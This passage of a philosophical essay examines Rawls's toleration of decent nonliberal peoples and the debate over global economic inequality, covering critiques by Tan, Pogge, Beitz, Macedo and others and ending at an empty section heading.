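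Rawls argues that decent institutions have features that deserve respect, so the case against sanctions does not rest only on the prudential concern that liberal governments might miscalculate or act arrogantly. Toleration still falls short of approval, since he concedes that a world of liberal and decent peoples is not fully just by liberal principles.

Readers disagree about how much criticism Rawls allows. Tan (2005), in *International Toleration*, takes the principle to limit liberal peoples' judgments as well as their actions, and concludes that they have no principled ground for criticising decent peoples. Macedo (2004), in *What Self-Governing Peoples Owe to One Another*, thinks Rawls rules out even official criticism. Both readings go too far, since Rawls gives liberal peoples a right to raise critical objections, and the passage Macedo quotes is about subsidies. Rawls also allows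 private citizens to organise for Kazanistan's reform.

Rawls sets stricter limits on financial incentives. A liberal government might, for example, offer to pay for a new law school in Kazanistan if the country lets graduates of every religion become judges. Rawls thinks it unreasonable for a liberal people to make such subsidies part of its foreign policy, which should not even appear coercive. Nor should a body like the United Nations offer its members incentives to become more liberal, since this would cause serious conflict among them. However, a private foundation may raise the money. Kazanistan may also ask for a loan to fund reforms from an organisation like the International Monetary Fund, which should treat the request like any other. Rawls notes that the actual Fund often attaches political conditions to its loans.

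### The argument in six premises

Rawls gives his reasons over a few pages without numbering them. They amount to something like this:

1. The fact that a society is nonliberal does not by itself show that others may impose sanctions on it. (Moral)
2. Decent peoples can offer others fair terms and keep to them. (Empirical, when we apply it to real governments)
3. Decent peoples would accept the same principles for relations between peoples as liberal peoples would. (A claim about a hypothetical agreement)
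4. Denying a people respect as an equal requires strong reasons, and a decent people's lack of liberal institutions is not a strong enough reason. (Moral)
5. Denying this respect wounds the self-respect of the people and its members, and breeds bitterness and resentment. (Empirical)
6. A decent people is more likely to become liberal if liberal peoples respect it. (Empirical)

He concludes that liberal peoples should recognise decent peoples as equals.

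Rawls's opponents argue that nonliberal societies are always open to some kind of sanction because they fail to treat people as free and equal. Rawls replies that this begs the question, as he does to the global original position. He is right that the conclusion does not follow, just as a club's unfair treatment of its junior members does not give a rival club the right to fine it.

But few of his critics draw this conclusion. Tan distinguishes judging a government from enforcing the judgment. Military action must also be a last resort, with proper authority, a right intention, a reasonable chance of success and proportionate harm. Even Tesón, whom readers had taken to favour intervention against any illegitimate regime, later wrote that illegitimacy is not enough to justify intervention. So a critic can accept the first premise and still refuse to treat Kazanistan as an equal.

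Tan reports that Beitz accuses Rawls himself of begging the question by giving too much weight to a "pre-theoretical" idea of toleration. This objection seems fair, but it only means that neither side may assume its own answer is right.

By Rawls's definition, decent peoples can keep to fair terms. Some real governments plausibly can too, and may honor their treaties while treating part of their own population as second-class.

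It is less obvious that liberal and decent peoples would choose the same principles, because liberal representatives might well demand free speech and the vote for everyone. Freeman's explanation, which Tan discusses, is that each liberal representative cares only about justice in her own society. She wants every society to honour basic human rights because a state that abuses its own population could threaten world peace, but she has no similar reason to insist that every society be liberal. This explanation makes Rawls's result consistent. However, it has the same weakness as his case against outlaw states, since the danger to neighbours is not the main reason to oppose slavery.

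### What respect can justify

Rawls accepts that liberals can fault a decent people such as Kazanistan for treating Miriam, the Christian schoolteacher who may not become a judge, as less than an equal citizen. They cannot accuse decent peoples of violating human rights, refusing to consult their members or ignoring dissent, but Rawls still needs a reason for toleration that outweighs the complaint about equality.

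Rawls gives two reasons for tolerating decent peoples. First, their institutions deserve respect for what they already do. Second, mutual respect between peoples creates a political climate that encourages liberal reform, and Rawls writes that the merits of this climate override the lack of liberal justice in decent societies. This second reason makes a moral conclusion depend partly on a prediction. If nonliberal countries turned out to reform faster when others kept them at a distance, the same reasoning would favour doing so.

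Some critics make the opposite prediction. According to Tan, Pogge and the philosopher Simon Caney think that withholding membership would affirm the demands of justice and also give decent peoples an incentive to become liberal. Tan's own example of peaceful encouragement is the European Union, which requires candidate countries to carry out liberal democratic reforms before joining. But these candidates want the considerable benefits of membership, so the example is less relevant to a religious society that already has what it wants and asks only for recognition.

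Rawls does not offer historical evidence for his prediction either. He argues that if liberal democracy is superior, liberals should be confident that a decent people will come to see its advantages, especially if no one insults them. That may be true of a country whose judges have already reformed the laws on women. It seems less likely where further reform would remove the rulers from their positions. I would not rely much on the prediction or its opposite.

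A different problem with the premise about resentment is that resentment counts in favour of respect only if the respect was already due. The rulers of a slave society would also resent exclusion, and nobody thinks that this gives them a claim to equal standing.

It also matters whose feelings we consider. Rawls says that disrespect may wound a people's individual members as well as the people as a whole, and a devout Muslim in Kazanistan might well take contempt for her country personally. Miriam might be encouraged to hear a foreign government say that she should be allowed to become a judge. Her country's law already ranks her below her Muslim colleagues, which has probably hurt her self-respect.

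Criticism need not be contemptuous, either. Tan observes that criticising an association that wants to abolish the liberal constitution does not in itself disrespect the association. He asks liberal governments to give reasons for their objections and reply in good faith to the answers, which treats the other side as capable of reasoning. The danger of resentment is therefore a good argument against insults and ill-informed lectures, but a weaker one against honest official criticism.

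The remaining claim is that decent institutions deserve enough respect that their members' unequal status is not a matter for outsiders. Rawls supports this claim by comparing toleration between peoples with toleration between citizens.

### The parallel with toleration at home

As in his 1993 lecture, Rawls held in the book that liberal peoples should treat a decent society much as a liberal state treats a reasonable doctrine.

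Tan objects that domestic toleration stops where a doctrine would replace the liberal constitution. A liberal state lets a church restrict the priesthood to men, but does not let it bar women from serving as judges. Tan points to a passage in *Political Liberalism* about believers who think that the salvation of a whole people justifies civil strife. Rawls accepts there that liberals may have to deny the doctrine outright. Rawls would not tolerate the domestic counterpart of Kazanistan, a religious movement that has taken over the government.

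Pogge (2001), in *Rawls on International Justice*, asks why Rawls does not give nonliberals within a liberal society the accommodation he gives decent peoples abroad. In one province of a liberal country, for example, almost everyone might belong to one church and want only its members to serve as judges. The national constitution forbids this, and Rawls would support the constitution. If the province were instead an independent country that met his conditions of decency, he would want liberal peoples to recognise it as an equal. Its religious minority would then have less protection only because of where the border was drawn.

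Rawls could reply with a point Nili takes from Nagel, that citizens share responsibility for their own country's laws but not for another country's. This is a good reason for liberals to be more concerned about injustice at home. But it does not show that they should treat injustice abroad as none of their government's business, or refuse to pay for a law school that might help end it.

In an earlier article, *Liberal toleration in Rawls's Law of Peoples*, Tan (1998) argued that the problem lay in political liberalism's own idea of toleration, not just in how Rawls applied it internationally. This argument has some force, because once liberals accept that reasonable people disagree deeply about religion, they need to explain why disagreement about religion's proper political role is any less reasonable. Rawls gives a firm answer for liberal societies, where he starts from the idea of citizens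 as free and equal, but he does not want to impose that starting point on everyone else.

In *Rawls, reasonableness, and international toleration*, Porter (2012) defends Rawls against the charge that he included decent peoples because he had already decided to tolerate them. On Porter's alternative account, as Pietro Maffettone explains it in *Toleration, Decency and Self-Determination in The Law of Peoples*, liberals owe a justification to nonliberals who are willing, for the right reasons, to comply with a liberal conception of justice. These nonliberals include believers at home who accept the liberal constitution and peoples abroad that accept the Law of Peoples. *The coherence and defensibility of Rawls' law of peoples*, a London School of Economics thesis, similarly treats Rawls's two theories as applications of public justification in different political contexts.

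This is a better parallel than the one between a church and a state, because it compares two agents who accept fair rules without sharing a liberal philosophy. It largely answers the charge of a double standard. But the believer at home accepts rules that also protect the members of her church from one another as equal citizens. Kazanistan's rulers accept rules that protect Miriam from slavery and persecution but let them bar her from becoming a judge. The rulers receive a justification they can accept, but it is not clear that Miriam does.

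In *Toleration and Reciprocity*, Blake (2002) explains why the difference is hard to remove. Within a society, agreement on reciprocal terms both produces stability and respects each individual's moral agency. In international relations, liberals have to choose between seeking stable relations with other states and respecting the agency of the individuals who live in them. This choice does not arise in the domestic argument, so we cannot use that argument to decide it.

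### Whether a shared doctrine requires oppression

Caney and the philosopher Blain Neufeld raise another difficulty, which Maffettone discusses at length. In *Political Liberalism*, Rawls holds that a democratic society could stay united around one comprehensive doctrine only if the state used its power oppressively. A decent hierarchical people takes its idea of justice from such a doctrine, so its unity would seem to require oppression too. If so, liberals would be respecting institutions that Rawls's own theory condemns.

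Maffettone replies that restricting differences is not always oppressive. A liberal state that makes every child attend school interferes with some ways of life, but few people call this oppression. To identify oppression, we need a standard for how a state should use its power. If the critics use a liberal standard, they assume that all societies should be liberal, which is the point in dispute.

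Maffettone also argues that Rawls was describing a problem of free societies, whose institutions produce the deep disagreement that only oppression could end. He suggests that people under decent institutions might be less divided on fundamental questions. He still expects some disagreement, and he insists that the government must take dissent seriously.

The reply succeeds against critics who count every departure from liberal rights as oppression. But they could appeal to Rawls's own requirement that members of a decent society recognise their legal duties as genuine. People in Kazanistan may find this harder as they stop believing in the official religion.

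Tan suspects that a society without visible dissent may be a successful tyranny that has stunted opposing views through indoctrination. If most people in Kazanistan agree because they have rarely heard an alternative, their agreement is weak evidence that the institutions deserve support. A decent people is not necessarily oppressive, but whether it is depends largely on what happens to members who change their minds.

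### Who is wronged

Miriam's own government wrongs her by liberal standards. It is harder to say whether liberal governments also wrong her when they treat that government as an equal.

Tan thinks Rawls's toleration "lets down" dissenters. He imagines women who want to question their subordinate political position but may do so only through male heads of households, religious leaders or tribal leaders, so the hierarchy they object to decides who speaks for them. If liberal peoples may not take sides, they leave the women to argue under their opponents' rules.

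Some people in Kazanistan may be content with their place. Tan does not think that cosmopolitans should force everyone to regard themselves as free and equal, and a devout Christian who believes that women should not be judges might not want Miriam's help. Her contentment may make the injustice less painful, but the law is still unjust to her, because it excludes her whatever she believes and the post would still be closed to her if she changed her mind.

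The freedom to emigrate is a weak remedy, even for someone another country will admit. Tan quotes Rawls's own remark in *Political Liberalism* that leaving one's country is "a grave step", because it means leaving the culture whose language we use to understand ourselves and our aims.

When other countries recognise Miriam's government, they let it borrow money and sell natural resources in its people's name. Tan, following Pogge, points out that they now allow this to any government in effective control, and that they could stop. If Kazanistan's rulers borrow from a foreign bank, Miriam's taxes will help to repay the loan. She can reasonably ask the foreigners who uphold this arrangement what gives the rulers the right to borrow on her behalf. A liberal government might say that it does her no wrong by failing to help her, since it cannot help everyone, but her complaint is about an arrangement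 that it helps to uphold.

Macedo argues that a people earns respect through collective self-government, which requires institutions that include dissenters, minorities and the most disadvantaged, and rulers who genuinely respond to them. He rejects the simpler argument that international principles must be thin enough for everyone to accept because the world is diverse. That argument would make justice depend on whatever views people happened to hold, so the standard would fall if intolerance spread.

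This is a stronger foundation than diversity. It also partly answers Buchanan's charge, which Macedo quotes, that Rawls "gives short shrift to dissenting individuals and minorities". If Miriam's community sometimes changes what the government does, the rulers have some claim to borrow in her name. But the argument makes equal standing harder to earn, because consultation that never changes a decision would not count as responsive in Macedo's sense.

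### Self-determination as a reply

Maffettone tries to show that liberal peoples would accept Rawls's modest principles for their own sake, even if no decent peoples existed. The representatives in the first agreement know that their societies are liberal, so they know that their citizens already have liberal rights. Writing the same rights into an international agreement would duplicate them and take away some of each people's control over its own affairs.

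Suppose every liberal people now accepts Rawls's difference principle for economic inequalities, and they make it part of their agreement. If voters in one country later prefer another liberal principle of distribution, they can no longer adopt it on their own. Maffettone thinks basic liberties raise a similar problem. A country with recurring political terrorism might decide to restrict speech that indirectly supports the terrorists, and he thinks its own citizens should make that decision, not the Society of Peoples.

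These drawbacks are real, but the argument from duplication proves too much. Liberal peoples have also abolished slavery at home, so by the same reasoning their agreement would not need to mention freedom from slavery. Maffettone accepts that human rights may limit self-determination and that the two need balancing, but we still need a reason to strike the balance where Rawls does.

An international rule could also require freedom of speech while leaving much of the detail to each country. Many European democracies have accepted a court that can rule against them on such matters, and they remain largely self-governing. Maffettone would say that extra protection against backsliding belongs to nonideal theory, whereas Rawls's representatives assume that every liberal society complies with its own principles. That is a fair account of Rawls's method, but it is less helpful to a government choosing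 a foreign policy, since actual liberal societies backslide.

Cosmopolitans have a more basic objection, which is that only the interests of individuals ultimately matter. Andrew Kuper argued in 2000 for moving beyond the Law of Peoples to a "cosmopolitan Law of Persons". Maffettone answers that a group can have a right to self-determination because the right serves its members' interests, so we need not treat the group as a person with interests of its own. He suggests that Rawls left individuals' interest in self-determination out of his account of domestic justice because he imagined a closed society, whose citizens could take their independence for granted.

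This makes self-determination acceptable from an individualist point of view, but it also limits what the right can justify. Miriam benefits from Kazanistan's independence because no foreign army occupies her town, and the people who make her laws speak her language and have to answer her community's objections. But she gains nothing from the rulers' freedom to stop her from becoming a judge. If the right depends on what it does for individuals, it provides a strong objection to invasion and to sanctions that would make everyone in Kazanistan poorer, but a much weaker one to an offer to fund a law school.

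The fairest way to defend Rawls is to admit that liberals' own commitments can conflict. Maffettone, citing David Reidy, describes two such commitments, one to justifying political principles to those who will live under them and the other to a liberal conception of social justice. Liberals can usually satisfy both at home, but abroad the first requires them to respect some societies that are unjust by the standards of the second. Liberals who tolerate Kazanistan do so for liberal reasons, so they have not become relativists. But they are balancing one liberal reason against another, and Maffettone does not try to settle how much weight each should have.

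### Equal standing or only non-intervention

Tan would tolerate less than Rawls does, but he would not isolate Kazanistan. He wants to keep it in the United Nations, since liberal states must be able to talk even to illegitimate governments. Special trading blocs, however, could make membership conditional on liberal reform. He treats accommodating decent peoples as part of nonideal theory, so liberals may have to live with nonliberal societies for now but should aim for a world in which every society is liberal.

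Rawls also hopes that decent peoples will become liberal, so this disagreement about ideal theory is narrower than it looks. How liberal governments should treat a decent people in the meantime matters more in practice.

Non-intervention survives all the objections, and cosmopolitans mostly accept it. I think much of equal standing survives too, for a reason that does not depend on the domestic parallel or on predictions about reform. Suppose Kazanistan and several liberal countries fish in the same sea. If Kazanistan keeps to its quota, it has a claim to an equal say in setting the next one. Its religious test is irrelevant to how many fish each country should catch, and a smaller share of the catch would hurt Christian fishing crews as well as Muslim ones.

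By itself, this reasoning would also give an equal say to a benevolent absolutism, which may keep its treaties just as well. Macedo's argument adds the missing requirement of representation. A king who consults nobody can keep a promise, but he has a weaker claim to have made it on his people's behalf. A people should have equal standing in making common rules if it keeps those rules and its government has some right to speak for its members. A decent people can meet both conditions, provided dissent is safe and sometimes effective.

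Rawls's ban on official incentives is harder to defend. He lets a private foundation pay for the law school, so he cannot think that every outside offer interferes with self-determination. A government's offer may be different because governments control armies and trade, so a poor country may suspect that refusing will have consequences. This is a good reason for powerful countries to be careful, but it does not justify a general rule against offers that the other country can safely refuse.

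Punitive tariffs differ from incentives because they take away access to trade that Kazanistan already had on fair terms. This would happen if a liberal country taxed Kazanistan's exports until Kazanistan abolished the religious test. Tan allows trade disincentives "under appropriate conditions", but ordinary workers, including Christians, would bear much of the cost. Excluding Kazanistan from a trading bloc falls between an incentive and a sanction, and which it is closer to depends on whether the country can trade fairly without joining.

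Countries can have equal standing without pretending that each other's laws are just, as long as each can officially criticise the other. Tan thinks the United Nations should be able to discuss capital punishment in the United States, and he criticises Senator Jesse Helms for dismissing a 1998 UN-commissioned report on the subject as "dead on arrival". Kazanistan's delegate should be free to raise the same subject, and the American delegate should be free to raise Miriam's exclusion.

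The surviving argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion than Rawls's, but a stronger one than non-intervention alone. Decent peoples should have an equal part in making the rules that bind all peoples, and liberal governments should not coerce them into becoming liberal. Liberal governments may still officially criticise decent peoples and offer to pay for reforms.

Pogge also asks whether the global order must accommodate decent societies even if none exist. Promising equal standing to any society that is decent does no harm if none yet qualifies, and it might give a reforming government something to aim for. The promise becomes harmful if liberals lower their standards for existing governments to leave room for an imaginary one.

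## Economic inequality between peoples

Two peoples can have an equal say over common rules even if one is ten times as rich as the other. Rawls did not regard such a gap as unjust in itself. He thought richer peoples must help poor ones reach a certain threshold, above which their wealth may diverge without limit. Critics asked why nothing like his difference principle applied between societies.

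### The duty of assistance

Rawls's eighth principle requires well-ordered peoples to help burdened societies, which are not aggressive but lack political traditions, skills and often material resources. The aim is for these societies to become able to manage their own affairs reasonably and rationally, and so to join the Society of Peoples. The duty ends once they can do this, however poor they remain compared with others.

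Rawls models the duty of assistance on the savings that one generation owes the next. *A Theory of Justice* (1971) requires people to save enough to establish just institutions and pass them on, after which net saving may fall to zero. Rawls follows John Stuart Mill, who thought that a society with just institutions could stop growing and valued the "art of living" above the "art of getting on". A country does not have to be rich to have honest courts and rulers who answer their critics, so Rawls sees no reason to require a people to be very wealthy or to require others to make it so.

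Freeman points out in *Rawls* that assistance to burdened societies must cover basic needs, which Rawls defines as whatever people need to take advantage of the rights and opportunities of their own society. This requires more than subsistence, which is already a human right, so a burdened society might need help with schools, roads and farming for a long time. Freeman also argues that assistance is a duty of justice, not charity. Within a society, the duty to save for future generations comes before the difference principle, and he infers that the duty to assist other societies should too. A rich government would then have to help burdened societies before working out what its own poorest citizens were due under the difference principle.

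Money is often essential, but Rawls doubts that it can change a political culture, and he admits that there is no easy way to change one. He puts more faith in giving advice and insisting on human rights, particularly those of women. His example is the Indian state of Kerala, which promoted women's education, property ownership and political participation. Its birth rate fell from 3.0 in 1979 to 1.8 in 1991, below China's, without China's coercive limits on family size.

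Donors may make their help conditional on respect for women's human rights. This is compatible with Rawls's ban on official incentives such as the law school for Kazanistan, because every decent people already accepts those rights, whereas equal access to office is a liberal demand.

### Why Rawls accepts the remaining gap

Rawls gives three reasons for reducing inequality within a country and asks whether each applies between countries. The first is to relieve hardship. The duty of assistance does this, and he thinks the size of the gap no longer matters once hardship is relieved.

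Inequality can also make poorer citizens feel inferior. Rawls thinks citizens of a poorer people with a liberal or decent government would have no good reason to feel this way, because each people decides for itself how much its wealth matters. If it wants more wealth, it can save more or borrow.

His third reason concerns political fairness. Rich citizens can buy influence over elections, and rich countries might similarly dominate international organisations. Rawls answers that peoples have equal representation in the original position, where they agree on fair standards of trade. He adds that peoples must correct any "unjustified distributive effects" of their organisations. He doesn't explain which effects are unjustified, although much of the dispute with egalitarians depends on the answer.

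Equal representation in Rawls's thought experiment does not protect a poor government from a rich company. In his 1994 article, Pogge describes foreign firms that bribe officials to accept hazardous waste or buy useless products, and foreign governments that finance their favourite local faction. He thinks it unrealistic to expect this corruption to end while income differences remain so large. If he is right, Rawls's representatives have a reason to prefer a more equal world, even though they care only about keeping their own institutions just.

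### Two principles from Beitz and a tax from Pogge

In 1979, Beitz proposed two principles for two situations. The first, his resource redistribution principle, applies to a world without trade, in which each country lives off its own labour and resources. Some countries have fertile land and oil, while others have neither. Nobody deserves to be born in a country with oil, and oil is not part of anyone's personality in the way a talent for the piano might be. Beitz argued that representatives who did not know what resources their own country had would therefore agree to share the benefits. The principle would give every society a fair chance to establish just institutions and meet its members' basic needs.

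The second situation is a world of trade and investment, which Beitz thought already amounted to a global system of cooperation. Here he extended the difference principle to everyone. The principle applies to persons, not countries, so the position to improve is that of the "globally least advantaged representative person" (Beitz, quoted in Tan, 2001, *Critical Notice*). A transfer that enriched a poor country's elite would not help satisfy the principle.

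Pogge wanted a proposal that almost any egalitarian could support as a first step. Under his global resources tax, each people keeps full control of the resources in its territory but pays a tax on whatever it extracts. Saudi Arabia, for example, would owe nothing on oil it left in the ground but would pay a proportion of the value of any oil it pumped, whether it used the oil or sold it. Pogge would extend the tax to pollution and to some uses of land, but he suggests exempting land that grows staple crops so that the tax does not raise food prices for the poor.

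Governments would pay the tax, but consumers would bear much of it through higher prices. Japan, which has no oil of its own, would contribute whenever it bought some. The tax would add more to the price of petrol than to the price of a museum ticket, because petrol contains more of the planet's resources.

The revenue would go to the governments of the poorest societies, according to their average income and population. Pogge ignores how equally each country divides its income, since a government that received more for having more poor people would have a reason to keep them poor. A government that diverted the money would lose it, and United Nations agencies or charities such as Oxfam might spend it in that country instead. If no one could use the money effectively there, it would go to other countries. Other countries would enforce the tax by imposing duties on trade with any country that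 refused to pay, so the scheme would not need a world government.

Pogge suggested raising up to 1 per cent of the world's product, or about $270 billion a year in 1994, which was less than the United States spent on defence. A tax of $2 a barrel on crude oil would have raised about a sixth of the total and added about five cents to the price of a gallon of petrol.

In *A Global Resources Dividend*, Pogge (1999) presented a similar scheme as a payment owed to the poor as part-owners of the planet. He compared their stake to preferred stock, which gives its holder a share of the profits but no control over the company. He now estimated the revenue at about $300 billion a year, or roughly $250 for each person in the poorest fifth of humanity, which was far more than their average annual income at the time.

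The word "dividend" reflects a disagreement about who owns what. If a rich country gives away part of its own wealth, it may reasonably expect some say over how the recipient uses it. Tan objects that this assumes the wealth rightfully belonged to the rich country, which is a question of justice that has to be settled first. For this reason, he classes Rawls's duty of assistance as humanitarian. Freeman counters the charge that assistance is mere charity by arguing that it is a duty of justice, but this does not resolve the question of ownership.

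Pogge turns one of Rawls's own arguments against him. The libertarian Robert Nozick treated free-market holdings as the natural starting point and Rawls's difference principle as a demand that the talented give some of theirs away. Rawls could reply that no economic system is the natural one, so people have to choose between whole systems of rules. Pogge argues that a country's unlimited ownership of its oil is likewise not a natural starting point, and that it places demands on resource-poor countries just as a resource tax would on resource-rich ones.

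### Two peoples, one of which saves more

Rawls's main objection to global egalitarianism relies on an example. Two liberal or decent peoples start with equal wealth and population. One decides to industrialise and save more, while the other prefers a more leisurely, pastoral life. Some decades later the first is twice as rich as the second, and Rawls asks whether it should have to pay taxes to the second.

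Suppose a pastoral country and an industrial one both begin with an income of $10,000 a person. The pastoral economy does not grow, and the industrial one grows by 2 per cent a year. After 35 years, income in the industrial country has doubled to about $20,000 a person, and after a century it is about seven times that of the pastoral country.

| Principle | What the industrial people owes after 35 years |
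|---|---|
| Duty of assistance | Nothing, because both peoples are well-ordered |
| Beitz's resource redistribution principle | Nothing, if the two countries have similar natural resources |
| Beitz's global difference principle | Transfers to the worst-off persons in either country, as long as these improve their prospects in the long run |
| Pogge's resources tax | A small tax on the resources it uses, with payments to the pastoral people only if they are poor enough to qualify |

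Rawls finds it unacceptable to tax a people that saved and industrialised for the benefit of one that chose leisure, and the case is persuasive. The first people gave up consumption for decades, while the second enjoyed leisure that it presumably valued more than the income. If the second now received part of the proceeds, it would have the benefits of both choices.

The objection applies mainly to the global difference principle, and even there Rawls overstates it. He says that under an egalitarian principle without a target, taxes would continue for as long as one people had less wealth than the other. But the difference principle allows inequalities that help the worst-off. If heavy taxes discouraged saving and so left the poorest people worse off in the long run, the principle would forbid such taxes. Transfers could still go on indefinitely, which troubles Rawls most.

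Pogge's tax is much less vulnerable to this objection. If it took 1 per cent of the industrial country's income, each person would pay $200 a year, which is about six months' growth at 2 per cent. The country would remain almost twice as rich as its neighbour, and it would be paying for the oil it burned and the air it polluted rather than for having saved.

Cosmopolitans answer that people often live with the results of choices they did not make. Someone born in the pastoral country in year 35 had no part in the decision not to industrialize. Tan takes up Beitz's comparison with children whose parents have made poor decisions. We do not usually hold such children responsible for their condition, and within a single society Rawls wanted fair equality of opportunity partly so that children's prospects would not depend on their parents' class.

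Rawls stipulates that both peoples are "free and responsible", but his example covers decent peoples as well as liberal ones. If Kazanistan were the pastoral country, its rulers would have consulted Miriam's community before making the decision, but she could not have voted them out for it. Tan makes a similar point about hierarchical societies generally. This makes Rawls's appeal to a people's choice less convincing for the decent societies he wanted to include.

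Rawls could answer that the older generation did no wrong, because it passed on just or decent institutions to its children and had no duty to save more for them. This answer clears the parents of blame but does not explain why the child should have half the income of a child across the border.

Macedo's better reply is that income is a poor measure of how well a people is doing. France and the United States have made different choices about work, leisure and public services, so France might have a lower income without being worse off overall. Likewise, a child in the pastoral country inherits its leisure as well as its lower income. This reply is plausible when the neighbours are twice as rich, but if they are seven times as rich, they may also be able to outbid her country for doctors and imported medicines. Her leisure then looks less like fair compensation for the lower income.

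But her complaint does not show that the two countries should have the same average income. A general transfer would also go to the adults who chose the leisure, so it would make more sense to help with her education or let her move to the richer country if she wants to.

In Rawls's second example, population growth causes the gap. Both peoples treat women justly, but women in one country have fewer children and take a larger part in economic life, while women in the other freely hold religious values that favour large families. The first country becomes twice as rich. The children's complaint is even harder to dismiss in this case, since each has a smaller share of the country's wealth because their parents' generation chose to have more children.

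### Whether political culture explains poverty

These examples assume that a people's wealth depends mainly on its own decisions. Rawls believed this was broadly true in the real world. He thought a people's wealth arises from its political culture, its religious and moral traditions, and the industriousness of its members. He mentions Japan, which prospered with few resources, and Argentina, which had serious difficulties despite having many. He conjectured that, apart from marginal cases, any society could become well-ordered if it were sensibly governed.

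Rawls also cites the economist Amartya Sen's study of four famines, in Bengal, Ethiopia, the Sahel and Bangladesh. Sen found that the fall in food production need not have caused a famine in any of them if the government had distributed and supplemented the food there was. This is good evidence that governments matter, but it does not show that the rest of the world had no influence on what kind of government these places had, and Bengal was under British rule during its famine in 1943.

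Based on his conjecture, Rawls rejected Beitz's resource redistribution principle as unnecessary. This inference is more reasonable than it seems, because the principle aims only to give each society a fair chance to establish just institutions and meet its basic needs. Sharing resources adds little if good government is enough to achieve this, and the duty of assistance already applies to any society where it is not.

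But the conjecture may be false for some of the world's poorest regions. Macedo, who defends Rawls's conclusions, is reluctant to rely on it because of 2003 work by the economist Jeffrey Sachs. Sachs attributed persistent poverty in sub-Saharan Africa and the Andes largely to geography. Many people there live in places with a heavy burden of disease and far from navigable water, which makes trade expensive. Sachs was hopeful that aid for transport and medicine, together with lower trade barriers in rich countries, could help. His explanation makes it unfair to attribute these regions' poverty to their people's lack of industry, though it doesn't refute Rawls's claim that a poor country can be well-ordered.

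Pogge has a different objection, which applies even where bad government is plainly the immediate cause of poverty. He calls Rawls's approach "explanatory nationalism", a phrase that Tan also uses against Rawls. Comparing Japan with Argentina may explain why one is richer, but not how much poverty there is in the world as a whole. Pogge compares this to suicide, where individuals' reasons for killing themselves do not together explain a country's suicide rate. Similarly, international rules might cause a great deal of poverty even though national differences determine where it occurs.

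Two of these rules, which Pogge calls the international resource privilege and the international borrowing privilege, concern what rulers may do in their people's name. Suppose a general seizes power in a country with large oil fields. Foreign companies buy the oil from him, and other governments treat them as its lawful owners, although a person who buys a stolen car does not normally become its owner. The general can also borrow from foreign banks, and the country will still owe the money after he has gone. He can spend the oil revenue and the loans on the soldiers who keep him in office. In his essay on the dividend, Pogge notes that payments for Nigerian oil went to a "kleptocracy" that could use them to entrench its rule.

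These privileges suggest another explanation for Rawls's observation that countries rich in resources often do badly. A coup is worth more in a country with more oil to sell. Political culture may still matter, since Norway has a great deal of oil but has not had coups. But a rule that rewards whoever captures the treasury will probably make a country's political culture worse.

Rawls could condemn the resource and borrowing privileges that Pogge describes without accepting any egalitarian principle. Well-ordered peoples could refuse to buy resources from outlaw states or to enforce their debts, and this would help burdened societies develop better institutions. So Pogge's examples are a strong argument for changing the rules of trade and lending, but a weaker one for limiting inequality between peoples that already govern themselves well.

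### Whether there is a global basic structure

Buchanan faulted Rawls for neglecting global institutions and argues that the world, like a single society, has a basic structure. He keeps Rawls's use of representatives of peoples rather than of individuals. According to *Global or National Justice?* (Stoian 2012), Buchanan thinks that if these representatives took the global structure into account, they would adopt principles of equal opportunity for peoples, democratic participation in global institutions and limits on economic inequality.

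Stoian accepts that the global order deeply affects people's lives but denies that it needs the same principles as a state. He borrows a distinction from the political theorist Laura Valentini between coercion by an agent, such as a government, and coercion by a system of rules. A state must use coercion by an agent to keep its citizens cooperating, while the global order coerces only through rules, and Stoian thinks reform could make it less coercive. In a world that fully realised Rawls's principles, internally just peoples could choose whether to enter economic relations with others.

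This reply depends on how free a poor country is to refuse terms of trade. A country that imports its medicine and fuel cannot simply withdraw from world trade if it dislikes the terms. Stoian points out that all countries have an equal vote in the United Nations General Assembly, but the Assembly does not set tariffs or interest rates. Reform might give poor countries better terms, but it would then achieve some of what Buchanan wants his principles to achieve.

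Freeman objects to applying the difference principle globally. The principle is a rule for designing property law, contracts, taxes and other economic institutions, and he argues in *Rawls* that it cannot simply be used to divide up an existing stock of wealth. It therefore needs a legislature to apply it and a legal system to apply it to, and there is no global version of either. A government that designed its own laws to benefit the world's poorest people would have no control over the laws under which most of them live. Freeman also argues, in his 2006 article, that the principle expresses a kind of reciprocity that suits only free and equal citizens who produce and govern together.

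This is a serious problem for Beitz's global difference principle, but a much smaller one for Pogge's tax, which existing governments could collect and pay out through a body such as the World Bank. Freeman concedes that Rawls's rejection of *every* global principle of distribution is harder to defend than his rejection of the global difference principle.

Macedo offers a broader defence. Citizens of a self-governing people make property law, levy taxes and may conscript one another to fight. Because they have this much power over each other, they owe each other a justification for the inequalities that result. He thinks it would be unreasonable to make people responsible for the welfare of foreigners whom they do not govern, even when those foreigners suffer bad luck. An earthquake is nobody's fault, but a people sets its own building codes, so Macedo thinks it makes little sense for countries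 to pool risks that they do not jointly regulate.

This is a good explanation of why a French citizen might owe more to a poor person in Marseille than to one in Lima, but it doesn't explain why France should own whatever lies beneath its soil. Countries hold territory and resources under rules that other countries recognise and, if necessary, help to enforce. Countries already share these rules even though they don't share a legislature, and a people without resources can ask why it should accept them.

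Macedo also limits his defence to peoples considered apart from their history. He thinks countries that have profited from colonial rule, used their power to gain unfair advantages or imposed unfair trade rules may owe compensation. Such cases account for a large part of the world's actual inequality. He and Pogge could therefore agree on many present debts while disagreeing about what peoples would owe each other if none of this had happened.

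### Whether decent peoples would refuse

In his 1993 lecture, Rawls gave a further reason for leaving out an egalitarian principle. Hierarchical societies reject liberal principles of justice at home, so he thought we could not expect them to accept such principles in dealing with other peoples. In the 1999 book, he relied mainly on the savings and population examples instead.

Toleration of nonliberal peoples is not a good argument against economic equality between peoples. Rawls himself insists that a people may reasonably claim equality abroad without practising it at home, and Tan sees no reason to exclude economic equality. Kazanistan, Rawls's imagined decent society, could accept revenue from a resources tax without changing its rules about judges. Nonliberal countries also tend to be poorer, so many of them would gain from such a tax.

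Pogge observes that the main opponents of his proposal are rich liberal societies. He says it would be perverse for them to tell the rest of the world that they care deeply about equality but must keep their money because others do not share their values. He also doubts that the rulers of hierarchical societies speak for those who would benefit most, such as poor women and rural labourers.

Toleration is a better reason for rejecting a global difference principle that applies to individuals. That principle would require Kazanistan to arrange its economy for the benefit of the worst-off, which its common good idea of justice might not require. Tan accepts this implication because he thinks liberals should not compromise on equality within societies either. But someone who agrees with Rawls about toleration can reject the principle and still support a tax between peoples. Even Pogge's tax would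 involve some interference, since a government that neglected its poor could lose the money. However, a people that disliked this condition could decline the payments.

### Where the two sides nearly meet

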